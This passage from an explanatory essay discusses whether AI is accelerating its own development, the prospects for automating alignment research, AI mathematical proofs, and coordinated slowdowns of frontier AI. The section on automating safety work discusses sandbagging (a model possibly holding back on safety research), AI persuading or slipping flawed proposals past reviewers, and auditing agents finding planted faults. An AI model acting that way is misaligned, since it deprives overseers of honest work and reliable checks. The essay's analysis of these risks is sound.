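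So far, models' capabilities show no clear bend to match the one in loss. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's researchers find no matching break in two broad indexes of capability. To explain the mismatch, they hypothesize that models differ in how much they gain from producing more text before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three of its four measures, but those three are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

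### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Safety researchers would have the most trouble keeping up if AI progress kept accelerating, which could happen if AI did more and more of the work of improving AI. The evidence on this comes from inside AI companies and is conflicting.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant overall acceleration, and that AI had automated some parts of research but people remained involved. AI was writing most of the company's production code, yet about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's own index of capability had risen at a steady rate.

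These findings fit together better than they may seem to. If AI takes over a fraction f of the work and does it s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s)

Suppose writing code takes 30% of a research team's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The team works only about 1.4 times as fast, because it still has to choose experiments, wait for computers and argue about the results. It would have to save half its total time to double its speed.

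Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR spent months examining Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that capabilities there had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the change, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Some well-informed people had expected a much smaller speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, had forecast 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

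This estimate may be right, but outsiders can't properly check it and have to take much of it on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers, and that much of this evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

DeepMind's position may also have changed. On 29 November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The phrase here means AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors. AI could help a lot with that even if the company could not measure an overall acceleration, or the situation may have changed in a few weeks.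 In either case, an interview is weaker evidence than a safety report.

Even if METR is right about Anthropic, AI progress won't necessarily keep accelerating. Tom Davidson now thinks it much more likely that AI will soon be able to do all of AI research (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). Davidson's view has changed less on whether progress would then keep accelerating with a fixed supply of computers. A twofold speed-up is evidence against the strongest claims that computing power holds research back, but computing power could easily begin to limit research later, when there are plenty of artificial researchers and not enough chips to run their experiments.

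### Fast growth is not a sudden jump

We can't tell from these measures whether a discontinuity is coming. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months is growing very fast but steadily. The bend in OpenAI's loss is a change of slope, whereas a discontinuity would be a sudden drop. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise the usual rate of progress, but that including the internal models makes the trend look more like general acceleration.

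A discontinuity, as the early case used the term, also requires one system to be far ahead of all others. A curve of the best score at each date doesn't show how far behind the second-best developer is, but it does show how much a given lead in time adds to capability. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a developer three months ahead can automate tasks about 1.8 times as long as its rival can. At half that pace, the ratio is about 1.3. Faster growth therefore makes the same lead in time a larger lead in capability, though a ratio of 1.8 is far from enough to dominate the world.

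Averages across skills can also hide a jump in one dangerous skill. If a general jump were coming, the capability curve might look just as it does now.

The case for testing and correcting AI depends on steps in capability being small enough to learn from, which the evidence so far mostly supports. It also depends on having enough time between steps. If it takes six months to find a fault, understand it and test a remedy, the length of tasks AI can complete will have more than tripled in the meantime.

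### Letting AI do the safety work

Safety research might keep up if AI did most of that work too. In 2023 OpenAI announced a four-year plan to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, run many copies of it, and use them to work out how to align much more capable systems. The team behind the plan broke up in 2024, but several laboratories now rely on some version of the idea. Shah and colleagues, for example, expect AI to do much of the safety work if progress becomes very fast.

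In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein were happy to leave some problems to later machines, but concentrated on ones they thought people couldn't safely delegate. Delegating a task requires some reason to trust whoever does it, and people lack that reason with an AI until somebody solves the design problems. For example, people who don't know how to make an AI report honestly can't rely on an AI to tell them how.

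Yudkowsky and Soares argued in 2025 that an AI weak enough to be harmless is unlikely to solve alignment for a superintelligence, and that one clever enough to solve it would be dangerous to rely on. They also doubt that anyone could recognise the right answer. Human experts already disagree about which approaches to alignment are any good, so an AI trained to satisfy those experts might learn to persuade them.

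Supporters of automation reply that the work can proceed in steps. A system around human level could help to align a slightly better one, which would help with the next. While the systems are still fairly weak, people can treat them as untrusted, checking their work and limiting what they can access. Carlsmith's 2025 essay on whether people can safely automate alignment research emphasizes the difference between experimental and conceptual work. If an AI reports that a new training method halves the rate of lying, others can repeat the experiment. To judge its claim that a certain definition of honesty is the right one, they have to think it through, and they may be wrong.

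A made-up example shows how much depends on checking. Suppose AI researchers produce many proposed solutions and 1% of them are correct. Human reviewers accept 90% of the correct ones, but also accept 10% of the wrong ones. Then the share of accepted proposals that really are correct is

(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 8%

If the reviewers accepted only one wrong proposal in 10,000, the share of accepted proposals that are correct would rise to about 99%. With checks that strict, it hardly matters where a proposal came from or how many bad ones came with it. If the checks are weak, more output means a larger number of convincing mistakes, and an AI trying to get something past the reviewers would succeed more often than chance.

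Results so far fit this division fairly closely. In July 2025 Anthropic described agents that examine other models for hidden faults. Working alone, one of these agents found the cause of a planted fault in 13% of attempts. The rate rose to 42% when the researchers combined the findings of many runs. In 2026 Claude successfully reduced ten kinds of alignment failure, also on tasks with a score.

METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which is ordinary safety work. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are rather discouraging for anyone who hopes that AI will soon settle the conceptual questions, although models are improving on tasks of this kind.

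Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #194* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks, but the reason is unclear. The model may lack the skill, in which case more training could help. Or it may be able to do the work but hold back, which would be an example of the danger described in the 2014 argument. More training might then only teach it to hold back less obviously. Developers need to find out which explanation is right before they give such a model much of the safety research.

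Even AI systems that do research honestly and well wouldn't necessarily help safety work catch up, because companies will also use them for capability research. Suppose a laboratory needs three more years of capability research to build a very dangerous system and three more years of safety research to make it safe. If AI makes safety research twice as fast and capability research four times as fast, the laboratory will be able to build the system in nine months but won't know how to make it safe for eighteen. AI may well speed up capability research more, because that research has plenty of numerical scores to aim at.

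### What the mathematical proofs show

AI's results in mathematics in the autumn of 2026 count against the view that the design problems are too hard for AI. That October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns networks in which each link carries a rule, so that the choice made at one end fixes the choice at the other. It states that telling whether nearly all the rules can be satisfied at once, or hardly any of them, is in general at least as hard as every problem in a large class called NP. For many practical scheduling and allocation problems, this means that no fast method can do even slightly better than the standard approximations, unless every problem in NP has a fast method.

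In November, mathematicians proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture, with the help of AI. The hypothesis states where a certain function equals zero, and so how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

These were among the most famous open problems, and good mathematicians had spent whole careers working on or near them. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. So people can't rule out AI solving the design problems on the grounds that they need a kind of originality it lacks.

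But somebody had already stated both problems exactly, and a program can often check whether a proposed proof works. OpenAI published a version of the Unique Games proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Reviewers almost never accept a wrong answer in this situation, so a system can make thousands of bad attempts and waste only computing time. It can also learn by reinforcement, because the checker supplies the reward.

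Some of the design problems look like this. Others don't yet, and a few sit awkwardly in between.

| Design problem | What would count as a solution | Can others check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable probabilities for unproved mathematical statements | An algorithm, with a proof that it meets a stated standard | Yes. Garrabrant and colleagues gave a very slow one in 2016 |
| Trusting a more capable successor | A theorem about what one formal reasoner can prove about another | Yes, once somebody fixes the rules of reasoning |
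| Showing that a particular network always obeys a precise rule | A proof about that network | Yes, but the proof may be impractically hard to find |
| Predicting how a new model will misbehave | Accurate forecasts, made before the tests | Partly, and only for faults that the tests bring out |
| Letting people correct or shut down the system | No agreed definition, though several simplified ones exist | Only for the simplified versions |
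| Specifying what people value | No precise statement | No agreed way |

An AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis may well be able to finish the work in the first two rows of the table, which was close to the centre of the institute's programme in 2014. But someone would still have to show how a theorem about an ideal reasoner applies to a network with billions of parameters.

Problems in the lower rows need a good definition before anyone can prove anything about them. Mathematicians and engineers have sometimes defined ideas that seemed hopelessly vague, as Alan Turing did for computation in 1936 and Claude Shannon did for information in 1948. AI could propose hundreds of definitions of corrigibility and work out the consequences of each, which might save people years. Somebody would still have to judge which definition captures what people want, and results on METR's philosophical tasks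 suggest that models are weaker at this kind of judgment.

Cryptography shows that a system can fail even after it has been proved secure. In the 1980s researchers defined what it means for a code to be secure, and they have proved many codes secure under such definitions, given certain assumptions. In 1996 Paul Kocher showed that an attacker could recover secret keys by timing a computer's calculations. The definitions didn't take time into account, so even a flawless proof would not have protected against this attack. Cryptographers then began to design against it. People might not get the chance to make such a fix with a superintelligence that was looking for whatever its designers had left out.

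The row on proving things about networks deserves more attention than it gets, because AI has made proofs much easier to produce. Engineers could ask for a proof that a small piece of software around a model always enforces a spending limit, or never sends data outside a sandbox, because they can state such rules exactly. Such a proof wouldn't make the model itself trustworthy, but it would strengthen the outside controls that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, and it would have been useful at OpenAI in July.

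### Slowing down

If safety work can't speed up enough, developers could slow capability growth. If horizons doubled every 7.2 months instead of every 3.6, they would grow 32-fold during a three-year safety project instead of 1,024-fold.

Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown in June 2026, and the statement *Pacing the Frontier* followed in July. Pacing is less restrictive than the halt requested by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, because developers would keep building more powerful systems, but slowly enough for people to learn to understand and monitor them. A coordinated slowdown also differs from Anthropic's earlier promise to pause alone, which it dropped in February, because each company would slow down expecting others to do the same.

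Pachocki has since proposed a more definite version. As Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, laboratories would adopt common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Laboratories could keep their existing models and would not have to finish a theory of alignment first. The pace of capability would depend on progress in safety, which is the subject of step 3. The proposal's effect would depend heavily on the milestones, because if they were easy to pass, companies would cross each limit on schedule without slowing down.

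Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, but he thinks basing a limit on loss has drawbacks. One that Lorica highlights is that companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Another is that companies could spend the waiting time finding better training methods. They would then use all of these methods at once when the limit lifted.

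gw's account of OpenAI makes this worry more concrete. If loss fell so quickly in 2026 because two years of research arrived together, that is roughly what a badly designed limit could produce on purpose. A limit on training that leaves research alone might turn smooth progress into the sort of jump that people who test and correct AI are least able to handle. Limits on several measures would help, and so would making companies use the time for safety research, but neither is easy to enforce. Mowshowitz adds that different companies split text into pieces differently and test on different data, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

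The usual objection to slowing down is that rivals won't. Coordination answers this for the companies that take part, but whether the others would overtake them depends on how far behind they are. A group of companies with a twelve-month lead could spend six months of it on safety and still be ahead, while a group with a one-month lead could do very little. Rival countries would also need a way to verify that the others had slowed down. Large training runs use tens of thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide, but research ideas are much easier to conceal, and improved methods will achieve the same result with fewer chips.

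Companies also have to keep their word, and Anthropic's dropped promise suggests that they may not when doing so would put them at a competitive disadvantage. Dario Amodei now wants legislation as well. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that Amodei's second essay on pacing the frontier sets out a five-part plan for what a law should include and steps Anthropic has taken on its own.

Other critics suspect regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. The leading developers would be proposing the measure, supplying the data and helping to set the limits, and rules they could easily meet might keep newcomers out. This is a good reason to have someone else set the limits and inspect the data, but a weaker reason to have no limits, because a cap on the most capable models would bind the leaders first and leave smaller companies free to catch up. OpenAI also gave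 up some competitive advantage by publishing its loss record, since competitors can now see more clearly where it stands. A company might still think that worthwhile if the resulting rules were favourable enough.

Delay would have real costs, however well people designed it. If advanced AI could cure diseases, people who might have lived will die while they wait. Suppose, very generously, that it would prevent half of the world's roughly 62 million deaths a year. A one-year delay would then cost about 31 million lives. Extinction would kill about 8.2 billion people, so counting only those alive today, the delay would save more lives than it cost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than

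31 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.4 percentage points

Someone who puts the risk at 10% can support the extra year if they believe it would remove about one twenty-fifth of that risk. If they put the risk at 0.1%, they should oppose the delay, because it would lose more lives than it could save. The year also has to go into work that makes the next system safer. If companies spent it stockpiling better training methods and learned little about controlling the result, those lives could be lost and the risk could end up higher than before.
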